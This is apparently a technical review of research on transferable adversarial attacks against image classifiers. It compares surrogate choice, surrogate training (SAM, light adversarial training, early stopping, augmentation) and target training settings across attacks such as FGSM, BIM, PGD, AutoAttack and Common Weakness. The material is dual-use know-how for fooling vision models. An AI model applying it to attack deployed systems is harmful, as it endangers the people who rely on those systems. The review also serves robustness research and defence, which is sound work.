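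Wu and Zhu argue that the similarity of two models can't explain asymmetric transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. This is true of similarity alone, but the first-order formula for transfer also includes the size of the target's gradient, which can differ between the two networks. Even this simple theory therefore allows some asymmetry.

Other papers also report asymmetric transfer. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that BIM attacks transferred better from VGG-16 to Inception v2 than in the other direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares a range of newer gradient attacks on Inception v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. All of them transferred markedly better from the transformer to Inception than in the other direction.

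### Why VGG looks like the best surrogate in one study and the worst in another

Su and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet networks, which gives 306 pairs, with FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and EAD, a relative of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates under every attack, targeted or untargeted. Most other networks' examples transferred well only within their own family. (Su and colleagues add that the most transferable family "may vary with different attacks", which is hard to square with this unless they mean the order behind VGG. They show the results as heatmaps and give no rank correlations.)

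In Wu's experiments, the VGG networks were the worst surrogates for every ResNet and DenseNet target. The attack can't explain why the two studies disagree, because they disagree under both FGSM and BIM.

How the studies count successes is also an unlikely reason. Both divide by all the examples. Su and colleagues required only the surrogate to classify the clean image correctly, so some of their successes are images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. But VGG networks are less accurate than most of the others, so the images they classify correctly are probably easy for the target too, which should make VGG surrogates look worse.

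Su allowed larger perturbations than Wu, 0.1 to 0.3 of the pixel range (about 25 to 77 levels) compared with 15 levels. Larger perturbations generally transfer better, and they may have helped VGG more than other networks, but VGG did well even at the smallest size Su used. The two studies also handled image size differently. Su's networks don't all take inputs of the same dimensions, so Su cropped some adversarial images and added a white border to others, and the border alone might cause errors.

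The most promising explanation is batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. Wu's VGG networks all had it, while Su's almost certainly didn't. The original VGG design lacks it, and Su and colleagues list an accuracy of 71.5% for VGG-16. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports 71.6% for VGG-16 without batch normalisation and 73.4% with it.

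Benz and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate without batch normalisation than from the same architecture with it. They also found that batch normalisation makes the surrogate less smooth, meaning that its input gradient changes more when the image changes slightly.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) compares BIM with PGD on a small VGG network, with and without batch normalisation, when the attacker has direct access to the network. Batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points under both attacks. PGD is a weak check on the BIM result, however, because its published settings switch off the random start, so the two attacks differed only in step size.

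ResNets and DenseNets also use batch normalisation, and they were good surrogates in Wu's study. The explanation therefore holds only if plain VGG networks are better surrogates than ResNets and VGG networks with batch normalisation are worse. That is possible. Running both kinds of VGG against Wu's targets at both budgets would settle it, but none of these studies did so.

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) offers some support. Petrov and Hospedales used plain VGG-16 and VGG-19, three Inception-family networks, and an ensemble of each group. They chose images that all five networks classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. They ran FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner with settings strong enough to fool the surrogate almost every time, then clipped every perturbation to the same per-pixel limit, which they varied from 0 to 150 levels. The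 shared limit addresses the problem that Carlini-Wagner normally stops at a much smaller perturbation than the other attacks. However, a BIM perturbation clipped to 15 levels afterwards isn't the one BIM would have found with a budget of 15.

The individual VGG networks were better surrogates than the individual Inception networks under all three attacks. Other results depended on the attack:

- The VGG ensemble was the best surrogate under FGSM. Under BIM it was best only for small perturbations, and under Carlini-Wagner the two ensembles were the worst surrogates of all.
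- Xception and Inception v3 were about level under FGSM, but Xception was ahead under Carlini-Wagner.

### Depth and size

Wu and colleagues also reported that deeper surrogates transfer less well, and recommended against using them. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples crafted on a classifier with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks on about 63% of images, while those crafted on one with eight hidden layers fooled shallower networks on about 30%. They found a similar pattern for ResNets on CIFAR-10, with an exception. Both experiments used only FGSM.

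The ImageNet results let us check the claim with BIM. Against VGG targets, ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than ResNet-101 by 12 or 13 points under FGSM and by 12 to 16 under BIM. Against DenseNet-121, its lead falls from 7.9 points under FGSM to 2.3 under BIM. Against DenseNet-161, it leads by 1.3 points under FGSM, which could be noise, and trails by 7.4 under BIM. A second pair, ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, gives similar results. ResNet-34 is better against VGG networks under both 100-step BIM and its averaged-gradient version, but ResNet-152 is better against DenseNet-121, by 1 point under BIM and by 5 with averaged gradients. The advice to prefer shallow surrogates therefore held for VGG targets under every attack tried, but for DenseNet targets it depended on the attack.

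Size is also hard to separate from family in this evidence. In the 2020 version of the study, the surrogates with the most parameters are the VGG networks, and there are other reasons to expect those to transfer badly. Kurakin and colleagues isolated size better by scaling the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number and keeping the rest of the design fixed. But they measured only how well each network resisted attacks computed on itself. Repeating their experiment with transfer as the outcome would test the effect of size much better.

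### What two or three attacks can establish

Whether ResNet-18 or DenseNet-161 is the better surrogate for ResNet-101 depends on which of two attacks is used, so no single ranking of surrogates is correct for that target under every attack.

Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a finding fails under one attack in five, three attacks picked at random will still all support it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Misleading agreement is more likely in practice because researchers don't pick attacks at random. FGSM and BIM, for example, share a loss function and a sign step, and all six attacks in the asymmetry table are variations on them. Plain VGG's lead over Inception networks was tested more rigorously than Wu's findings, because the tests included Carlini-Wagner, which differs more from FGSM and BIM.

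Testing more attacks doesn't compensate for testing few models. Wu's 30 pairs come from six networks, with one trained copy of each. The finding that VGG networks make poor surrogates is based on two of those six, plus VGG-19 in a later experiment.

A study also has to report results for each attack separately, or readers can't see a reversal like the one for ResNet-101. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks, using medical images, but published the success rates for each surrogate and target only as averages over the attacks. Their rates are also doubtful because they used ImageNet networks without retraining them for the medical labels.

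### Network similarity as a predictor

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the similarity of two networks predicts how well attacks transfer between them. They used 20 convolutional networks and 14 attack variants, including FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and two attacks that query a model. They measured similarity by comparing how the networks' layers respond to the same inputs. No attack showed a consistent correlation between similarity and transfer across all the networks.

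They then trained a decision tree to predict the transfer rate from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For Carlini-Wagner, 71% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate when the attack was untargeted, and 91% when it was targeted. For PGD and FGSM together, the figures were 1% and 4%, and the tree did worse than guessing the average rate.

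Carlini-Wagner rates were much easier to predict to within one point because their standard deviation was only 3 points, compared with about 20 for untargeted PGD and FGSM. That could explain some of the apparently large dependence on the attack. The tree could also have done well without using similarity, because the number of layers largely identifies a network and a random split puts the same networks in both the training and the test set. Klause and Bunzel don't report a tree trained on layer counts alone, which would have shown how much the similarity scores added.

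Their "success rate" is also puzzling. It is 93% for Carlini-Wagner and 46% for untargeted PGD, the reverse of the order Su and colleagues found, and it is higher for targeted than for untargeted attacks. The numbers would make more sense as the accuracy the target retained. If so, their conclusions about which networks are vulnerable should be reversed. The comparison of how predictable the attacks are would still hold, because subtracting every rate from 100 doesn't change the size of the prediction errors.

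### Whether good surrogates stay good

The broadest comparison of surrogates comes from Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, with 48 networks and 100 images. They ran three transfer-oriented attacks: DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image, TAIG, which uses gradients integrated along a path, and DWP, which prunes the surrogate's weights. Instead of fixing a budget, they took the direction of each perturbation and measured how far the image must move along it to fool the target. Their score is

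$$T = \frac{d_{\text{query}} - d_{\text{transfer}}}{d_{\text{query}} - d_{\text{direct}}},$$

where the $d$ are average distances for an attack that only queries the target, the transfer attack, and an attack with full access to the target. If these are 10, 4 and 1, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A negative score means the attacker would have done better to ignore the surrogate and query the target.

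Under DI, some networks, such as the small transformer PiT, were good surrogates for almost any target, and at least one, DPN68b, was always bad. Maho and colleagues say the other attacks gave similar results, though with lower scores. They don't give a correlation between the surrogate rankings under different attacks, so we can't tell how similar the rankings are.

Their results on choosing a surrogate are more informative. They excluded surrogates from the target's own family and picked the network whose decisions on 200 ordinary images were most like the target's. Compared with a random choice, this raised the average score from −0.16 to 0.18 under DI, from −0.12 to 0.12 under TAIG and from −0.72 to −0.39 under DWP. Similarity measured by decisions, rather than by the responses of individual layers, therefore helped by a similar amount under all three attacks.

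The best attack varied, though. Maho and colleagues also ran four attacks with no component for improving transfer, including BIM and PGD. These did worse than DI on average, but BP (a method that looks for small perturbations) and DeepFool beat DI when a small perturbation was enough. DI scored 0.52 with the best surrogate for each image. Also choosing the best of the seven attacks raised the score to 0.65.

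## Experiments on how the surrogate is trained

Attackers who train their own surrogate can choose its architecture, and they can also augment the training images, add a penalty to the loss, train on adversarial examples or stop early. Zhang and colleagues compared the widest range of these training choices and repeated parts of the comparison with attacks other than PGD.

### Augmentation, regularisation and SAM under PGD

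Their surrogates were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on its ten-class subset, ImageNette. For each method, they trained three copies with different random seeds. They attacked four targets of other architectures per dataset. They don't state the denominator for the transfer rates in their tables.

Four of the methods augment the training data. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels. Cutout blanks out part of an image. Label smoothing moves some of the correct label's probability to the other classes. Zhang and colleagues tried each method at several strengths. For instance, mild mixup blends images with probability 0.1, and strong mixup with probability 0.9.

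Another four methods penalise gradients during training. Input gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradient of the network's raw outputs. Explicit gradient regularisation penalises the gradient with respect to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss $L$:

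$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert v \rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w + v).$$

In practice, each update moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

Under PGD at 4/255, 54.3% of examples transferred from the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. Mild mixup lowered this rate to 34.7%, mild label smoothing to 33.4% and mild cutmix to 29.3%, while mild cutout barely changed it (51.5%). Jacobian regularisation raised it to 74.2%, SAM to 76.1%, and the two together to 83.1%.

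Accuracy on clean images doesn't explain these differences. Strong cutmix gave a more accurate surrogate than ordinary training (95.9% against 94.4%), but only 13.5% of its adversarial examples transferred. Zhang and colleagues explain the results by gradient similarity and smoothness. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was 0.141. SAM raised it by 0.055, while mixup, cutmix and label smoothing each lowered it by about 0.1. Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother, but evidently not by enough to make up for the lower gradient similarity.

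Smoothness alone doesn't predict the order of the surrogates either. The two penalties on input gradients gave smoother networks than SAM did. But in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAM gave a better surrogate than Jacobian regularisation for 11 of the 12 combinations of target model and budget. On ImageNette, it gave a worse one for all 12.

### The check with AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues repeated both experiments with AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks. It first runs versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. It then runs a method that looks for small perturbations and a random search that uses no gradients, each only on images that the earlier attacks failed to turn adversarial. An ordinary surrogate rarely withstands PGD, so the random search probably produced few of the examples.

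The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ResNet-50 as the target. The changes are in percentage points relative to standard training, and the augmentations are the mild versions.

| Surrogate training | PGD | Change | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | | 62.9% | |
| Cutout | 78.7% | −1.2 | 62.4% | −0.5 |
| Mixup | 57.1% | −22.8 | 48.5% | −14.4 |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | −32.4 | 54.3% | −8.6 |
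| Cutmix | 46.4% | −33.5 | 39.6% | −23.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | +7.9 | 80.2% | +17.3 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1% | +14.2 | 78.9% | +16.0 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 94.2% | +14.3 | 82.3% | +19.4 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 96.0% | +16.1 | 85.9% | +23.0 |
| SAM | 97.5% | +17.6 | 88.4% | +25.5 |

Every change keeps its sign, and SAM still ranks first. Under AutoAttack, SAM does better than Jacobian regularisation in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in all 12 on ImageNette. The order of these two methods therefore depends on the experiment and hardly at all on which of the two attacks is used. The experiments differ in the surrogate's architecture and the use of pre-training as well as in the dataset.

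SAM raises the success rate by more percentage points under AutoAttack than under PGD, but it multiplies the odds of success by almost 10 under PGD and by only 4.5 under AutoAttack.

Label smoothing is the clearest case of attack dependence. It divides the odds by 4.4 under PGD and by 1.4 under AutoAttack, and its effect in percentage points is also much weaker under AutoAttack. The loss there is 8.6 points, about the size of the error bars (7.9 points for standard training and 9.4 for label smoothing), so someone who had used only AutoAttack might have reported no effect.

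The order of mixup and label smoothing also changes. For all four CIFAR-10 targets at 8/255, mild mixup gives the better surrogate under PGD, by 4 to 12 points, while label smoothing gives the better one under AutoAttack, by 4 to 9 points. The order also reverses at 16/255. The error bars under AutoAttack overlap, and all four targets share the same three surrogates per method, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results. But mixup's clear lead under PGD certainly does not hold under AutoAttack.

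None of this occurs on ImageNette. Against DenseNet-121 at 8/255, label smoothing lowers the success rate by 28.0 points under PGD and 26.8 under AutoAttack, and mixup gives a higher rate than label smoothing under both. For ordinarily trained surrogates, AutoAttack's rates are within about two points of PGD's for every target and budget, as we would expect if AutoAttack were effectively another run of PGD. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's rates for such surrogates are 8 to 17 points below PGD's. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack to confirm that their conclusions were consistent, and they don't discuss this gap. The step sizes might be responsible, or AutoAttack's later components might have contributed more examples than I have assumed for label-smoothed networks, which can resist an attack on the usual loss.

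### The check with momentum and altered inputs

AutoAttack is designed to fool the network it runs on, and none of its components is meant to improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues also tried two transfer-oriented attacks on CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM and DIM (which adds momentum to DI's random resizing). They ran these only on standard surrogates, SAM surrogates, and surrogates trained with both SAM and Jacobian regularisation. In these experiments, AutoAttack is therefore the only check on the results for augmentation and adversarial training.

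SAM's advantage persisted when the attack used momentum. At 4/255 it was 15 to 25 points, depending on the target, compared with 18 to 22 under PGD. The PGD figures come from a separate run, so the small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues report that the better surrogates also remained better under DIM. The surrogate trained with both SAM and Jacobian regularisation did better with plain PGD than the standard surrogate did with either transfer-oriented attack.

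The results of a smaller experiment on ImageNet were less uniform. It compares standard and SAM-trained versions of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, at 16/255. The table shows how transfer changed when the SAM version replaced the standard one.

| Surrogate | Target | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | DenseNet-121 | 37.6% to 69.9% | 75.3% to 95.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | DenseNet-121 | 35.7% to 55.8% | 66.4% to 78.1% |
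| ViT-B/16 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 27.6% to 40.5% | 43.8% to 79.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 29.7% to 43.9% | 54.4% to 72.3% |

Against DenseNet-121, the gain in points is smaller under DIM than under PGD. For ViT-B/16 this is a ceiling effect, since the odds rise by a factor of 7 under DIM and about 4 under PGD. For ViT-B/32 the gain is a little smaller under DIM in both points and odds, and against another ordinary target it fell from 14.4 points under PGD to 0.5 under DIM. Against the adversarially trained target, the gain from ViT-B/16 rose from 13 points under PGD to 36 under DIM. The gain is always positive under both attacks, but an estimate of its size made with PGD could be much too high or much too low.

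These gains may not be due to SAM alone. The standard transformers were pre-trained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with mixup and other strong augmentation, while the SAM versions were trained from scratch without such augmentation. Given the CIFAR-10 evidence, leaving out mixup could itself have contributed to the gains.

An attack can also remove the advantage a surrogate gained from its training. LGV fine-tunes the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way, and attacks all of them. Targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 at 4/255 succeeded on 55.8% of images with a single SAM surrogate and 36.4% with a single standard one. After LGV with ordinary gradient descent, the success rates were 51.3% starting from the SAM surrogate and 53.4% starting from the standard one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning moves the SAM network out of the region of weights that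 made it a good surrogate. When the fine-tuning used SAM instead, LGV still did better than the single surrogate.

All of these checks use iterative attacks or packages built mainly around them. Zhang and colleagues didn't run FGSM, Carlini-Wagner or a feature-level attack on these surrogates. Their results are therefore good evidence about variants of PGD but much weaker evidence about attacks that search in a different way.

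### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces training images with adversarial versions computed on the network as it learns, which makes the network harder to fool. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposed using slightly robust networks, trained this way with very small perturbations, as surrogates for targeted attacks.

Zhang and colleagues varied the L2 length of the training perturbations from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette, and found that transfer first rose with this length and then fell. Their explanation is that a little adversarial training makes the network much smoother and reduces gradient similarity only slightly, while further training adds little smoothness and similarity keeps falling. The best perturbation length depended on both the dataset and the attack's budget.

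The benefit of a little adversarial training is larger and more consistent under AutoAttack than under PGD, at least on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the lightly trained surrogate beat the standard one in 8 of 12 combinations of target and budget, tied in one and lost in three. Under AutoAttack, it beat the standard one in all 12, by 2 to 19 points. The largest of the three losses was against DenseNet-121 at 4/255, where the lightly trained surrogate did 5.4 points worse under PGD but 2.4 points better under AutoAttack. That AutoAttack gain is well within the error bars, so it could be noise.

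The AutoAttack results cover only one strength of adversarial training per dataset. They support the rise in transfer but don't show whether the later fall, or the strength at which it begins, would be the same under another attack.

Some evidence for the rise also comes from an attack with a different loss. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports significantly stronger targeted transfer from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 surrogates trained with an L2 budget of 0.01 than from ordinary surrogates. One of its baselines is the Logit attack, which raises the network's raw score for the desired label instead of using the usual classification loss. With the slightly robust ResNet-50 as surrogate, this attack succeeded on 23.2% of images against Swin, a vision transformer. Optimising many local regions of the image as well as the whole raised that to 41.6%, so improving the attack still helped even with the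 better surrogate.

#### One attack on many architectures

*Defense That Attacks* tested adversarial training on a wider range of architectures, but its transfer benchmark used only one attack, MIG, at one budget, 16/255. MIG adds momentum to integrated gradients. At each step it averages the gradient over copies of the image ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and weights each pixel by its value.

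Four small networks served as surrogates, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. The benchmark measures the target's accuracy on attacked versions of 2,000 images, so lower numbers mean better transfer, and images that the target already got wrong count in the attacker's favour. The average accuracy of eight ordinarily trained targets fell from 78.3% on clean images to 32.9% on examples from standard surrogates and 26.6% on examples from adversarially trained ones.

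The advantage of 6.3 points is an average over 32 pairs of surrogate architecture and target, and adversarial training helped in 27 of them. Three of the five exceptions are pairs from the same family:

- from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, where the target's accuracy was 8.5% with the standard surrogate and 12.0% with the adversarially trained one
- from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, where it was 14.4% and 22.9%
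- from ViT-Tiny to ViT-B/16, where it was 33.9% and 39.5%

The other two exceptions are small. One is from EfficientNet-B0 to MobileNetV3, which shares some of its design. The pattern makes sense if a standard network's fine detail helps in attacking related models and adversarial training removes some of that detail. As we saw with BIM, a related surrogate's advantage over others can depend on the attack, so I would not assume the same exceptions would appear under FGSM or PGD.

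*Defense That Attacks* attributes the benefit to the features the networks use. In its example, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relies on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the standard version relies on feather texture and patches of background. The example is compatible with Zhang's account, but a few heat maps can't show that the features caused the transfer.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a similar explanation and finds stronger transfer from robust to non-robust systems than in the other direction. That comparison is weak evidence about which makes the better surrogate, because the target changes too. Robust targets are harder to fool with examples from ordinary networks, so the same asymmetry would appear even if robust surrogates had no advantage. *Defense That Attacks* avoids this problem when it compares both kinds of surrogate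 on the same targets.

#### How much the attack and budget could explain

Zhang and colleagues found that strong adversarial training hurts transfer, while *Defense That Attacks* concludes that adversarially trained models are better surrogates in general. The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the second study trained its surrogates on fairly small perturbations, with no pixel changing by more than 2/255.

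Even so, what counts as small depends on the measure. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3.0, which is towards the upper end of the range that Zhang tried on ImageNette and 300 times the budget in *Everywhere Attack*. A limit on each colour value and a limit on L2 length allow different perturbations, so we can't infer the effect of one from the effect of the other. But "slightly robust" clearly covers very different amounts of training.

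The attack budget probably matters a lot. In Zhang's ImageNette results, light adversarial training raised PGD transfer to MobileNetV2 by 8 points at 4/255, 41 points at 8/255 and 48 points at 16/255. A benchmark run only at 16/255 is therefore likely to make adversarial training look good. That budget is also eight times the training budget, so the attack can still fool a surrogate that resists smaller perturbations.

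The effect of using MIG is harder to guess. MIG averages gradients over several copies of the image, which should reduce the influence of local curvature and so give a rough surrogate some of the benefit of the smoothness that adversarial training produces. If so, adversarial training would have shown a larger advantage with PGD. *Defense That Attacks* compares MIG with PGD on five models and finds that MIG transfers better between convolutional networks and transformers, but it doesn't report how the advantage of adversarial training differs between the two attacks. Its models and code are public, so a researcher could run both attacks on the same surrogates at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 to separate the effect of the attack from that of the perturbation size.

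### Early stopping

One way to get a better surrogate with less computation is to stop training before the network reaches its best accuracy. Miller and Vosoughi (2020) tested this with six attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They trained five architectures for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), saved the networks during training, and attacked separately trained targets with a budget of 0.05, about 13 levels out of 255.

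The experiments used two feature-level attacks in addition to FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM. The Transferable Adversarial Perturbation attack (TAP) pushes the activations of middle layers away from those of the clean image. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts from a finished adversarial example, made here with BIM or MI-FGSM, and strengthens its effect on one chosen layer.

The table gives the accuracy of a GoogLeNet target on examples from a ResNet-18 surrogate. Lower is better for the attacker.

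| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Undertrained surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 35.42% | 5.61% | 29.81 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.64% | 5.62% | 21.02 |
| TAP | 27.96% | 17.18% | 10.78 |
| MI-FGSM with ILA | 17.09% | 6.35% | 10.74 |
| BIM with ILA | 16.76% | 6.04% | 10.72 |

Stopping the surrogate's training early improved transfer under all five attacks, and for the other four targets too. Miller and Vosoughi report that it also helped under FGSM, the only single-step attack of the six. This makes early stopping one of the better tested training factors, at least on whether it helps or hurts transfer.

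The size of the effect varies between attacks by a factor of almost three. ILA could gain less than BIM because it starts from a stronger position and has less room to improve. That can't explain the gap between MI-FGSM and TAP, which do about equally well from the fully trained surrogate. Early stopping still improves MI-FGSM by twice as many points as TAP.

The choice of surrogate also affects which attack looks best. Adding ILA to BIM cuts the target's accuracy by more than half when the surrogate is the fully trained network, but plain BIM does slightly better than BIM with ILA when the surrogate is the undertrained one.

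Miller and Vosoughi connect this to the curvature of the surrogate's loss. They estimated it for each surrogate throughout training and compared it with MI-FGSM's lead over BIM. The two rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.86. The flatness theory makes a similar prediction, but for flatness-seeking attacks rather than momentum. Successive epochs of one network are very similar, so the reported significance levels overstate the evidence, but the result appeared in all five architectures.

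By contrast, SAM's advantage in Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment was about the same with momentum as without. This may be because SAM helps mainly by aligning the surrogate's gradients with those of other networks, and momentum doesn't replace that effect. Neither study tests this explanation.

#### When to stop

The best epoch to stop training was the same for most attacks but could differ for TAP. Miller and Vosoughi chose the undertrained networks by how well adversarial examples made on them transferred, which slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping. An attacker with no access to the target would have to choose the epoch using other models. They argue that this is feasible because the best epoch hardly varied between targets, except under TAP.

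On ImageNet, Miller and Vosoughi report results only for MI-FGSM. Undertraining the surrogate improved transfer in 22 of 25 surrogate-target pairs. All three exceptions used MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, the only architecture whose curvature did not dip partway through training. On CIFAR-10, the effect was weaker for networks trained with Adam. It was absent for adversarially trained surrogates that could withstand iterative attacks, although Miller and Vosoughi tested those only with BIM.

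Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, looked more closely at the timing. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates and, after every epoch, used BIM to attack ten fully trained targets per dataset. On CIFAR-10, they divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For every target, the best surrogate came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first reduction.

They then cut the learning rate at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 in separate runs, and the peak in transfer moved with the cut. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. This is good evidence that the learning rate matters more than the number of epochs. Miller and Vosoughi's results are consistent with this. They cut the rate at epochs 30 and 60, and their best surrogates appeared between epochs 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65. The timing therefore seems to be similar for momentum and BIM, though TAP is again a possible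 exception.

Gubri and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. They trained surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 altered to contain mostly robust or mostly brittle features. If the explanation were right, transfer from the brittle-feature surrogate should have improved as training went on, but transfer from both surrogates peaked and declined at about the same times. Ordinary surrogates also transferred best at the same epoch to both kinds of target.

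This argument uses the BIM transfer rate to measure how similar two networks' representations are. That is risky if the rate also depends on how well BIM handles the surrogate's curvature. A late decline in the rate could mean that the features have become less similar, or that BIM has become less effective at finding them. Repeating the experiment with TAP, which targets features directly, would help distinguish these explanations.

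#### SAM compared with early stopping

Sharpness in weight space fell abruptly at each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked, and then slowly rose. This led Gubri and colleagues to train surrogates with seven methods designed to find flat regions of weight space. All seven improved transfer, and SAM beat early stopping by up to 28.8 percentage points. SAM worked best with an unusually large neighbourhood ρ, and surrogates trained this way needed full training rather than early stopping.

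They also combined SAM surrogates with nine techniques for improving transfer, a more varied set than Zhang's. Three alter the surrogate or use several versions of it, three transform the input or smooth its gradient, and three change how the attack takes its steps. They report that SAM improved these techniques. One of the nine, RAP, looks for adversarial examples in flat regions of the input space. SAM and RAP worked best together, which suggests that flatness in the weights and flatness around the adversarial example are at least partly separate advantages.

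## Experiments on how the target is trained

A defender chooses how to train the target but not which surrogate the attacker uses. The same training can affect a network differently in these two roles. For instance, a little adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate but a harder target. Defenders therefore can't rely on results about surrogates to decide how to train a target, and whether findings depend on the attack has to be tested separately for targets.

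### Learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 with SGD and varied one setting at a time. The settings were learning rate, weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero), momentum (how much of the earlier weight updates carries over into the next one) and batch size (the number of images per update). They ran two attacks on 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

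Common Weakness is a transfer-oriented attack that searches for a flat region of high loss where the gradients of several surrogates agree. Here it used ten surrogates of various architectures, all with default training. Square needs no surrogate. It queries the target up to 500 times per image and uses the output scores to guide a random search over square patches of noise.

The table gives the accuracy of a single target, averaged over three training runs, so higher is better for the defender.

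| Target's training | Clean images | Common Weakness | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (rate 0.1, decay 0.0005, momentum 0.9, batch 128) | 95% | 0% | 26–34% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
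| Batch size 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under Common Weakness from 0% to 48% but lowered it under Square from 26% to 13%. The networks and the budget were the same for both attacks, so whether the lower learning rate raised or lowered accuracy depended on the attack. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain under Common Weakness, because the target trained with momentum 0.99 had similarly low clean accuracy and gained only 4 points.

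For the other settings, the contrast between Common Weakness and Square is much less clear. The default configuration appears in four series of runs, and its accuracy under Square was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, so differences of a few points under Square could be noise. Weight decay of 0.000004 and a batch size of 2,048 helped a lot against Common Weakness but made no clear difference under Square.

The two kinds of robustness don't have to trade off. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of the four settings and found one with 87% clean accuracy, 51% accuracy under Common Weakness and 30% under Square. It combined a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, with very low weight decay and batches of 1,024. Picking the best of 100 combinations slightly overstates its performance. Adversarial training reached 69% and 68% under the two attacks at almost the same clean accuracy, but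 it takes far more computation.

The ImageNet experiment varied only the learning rate. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under Common Weakness from 11% to 20% and reduced accuracy under Square from 34% to 12%. Both changes were in the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, a 22-point loss that far outweighs the nine points gained under Common Weakness.

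#### What one transfer attack leaves open

Only the Common Weakness results support the claim that a low learning rate makes a target resist transferred examples, because Square doesn't use transfer. The same pattern appears in the appendix, which adds another architecture, MobileNetV2, in an ensemble of five, but no other transfer attack.

The result may carry over to other attacks, because the fall in gradient similarity at low learning rates, described earlier, doesn't depend on the attack. According to the first-order account, this fall should make any attack that starts out along the surrogate's gradient transfer less well.

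Common Weakness may also be too strong to show some effects. Accuracy under it was 0% for every learning rate of 0.02 or more, every momentum up to 0.95 and every batch size up to 256, so we can't tell whether changing these settings within those ranges makes a difference. A weaker attack, such as PGD on one surrogate, could reveal any difference.

A bigger worry is that all ten surrogates had default training. A target trained with a low learning rate is less smooth, which is how Zimmer and Karame explain its resistance, but it is also trained differently from every surrogate. The weight decay results weakly suggest that this mismatch matters. Accuracy under Common Weakness rose at both ends of the range, and smoothness would explain a rise only at the low end. However, the target at the high end was a poor classifier, which could account for the rise there. Training the surrogates at a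 learning rate of 0.0001 too would test the effect of the mismatch directly, and a determined attacker would probably try it.

### Optimiser

Ravikumar and colleagues concluded that the choice of optimiser is critical to transfer, whereas Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, found that it has little impact. The two studies used different attacks, but they also differ in nearly every other respect, so the attacks may not explain the disagreement.

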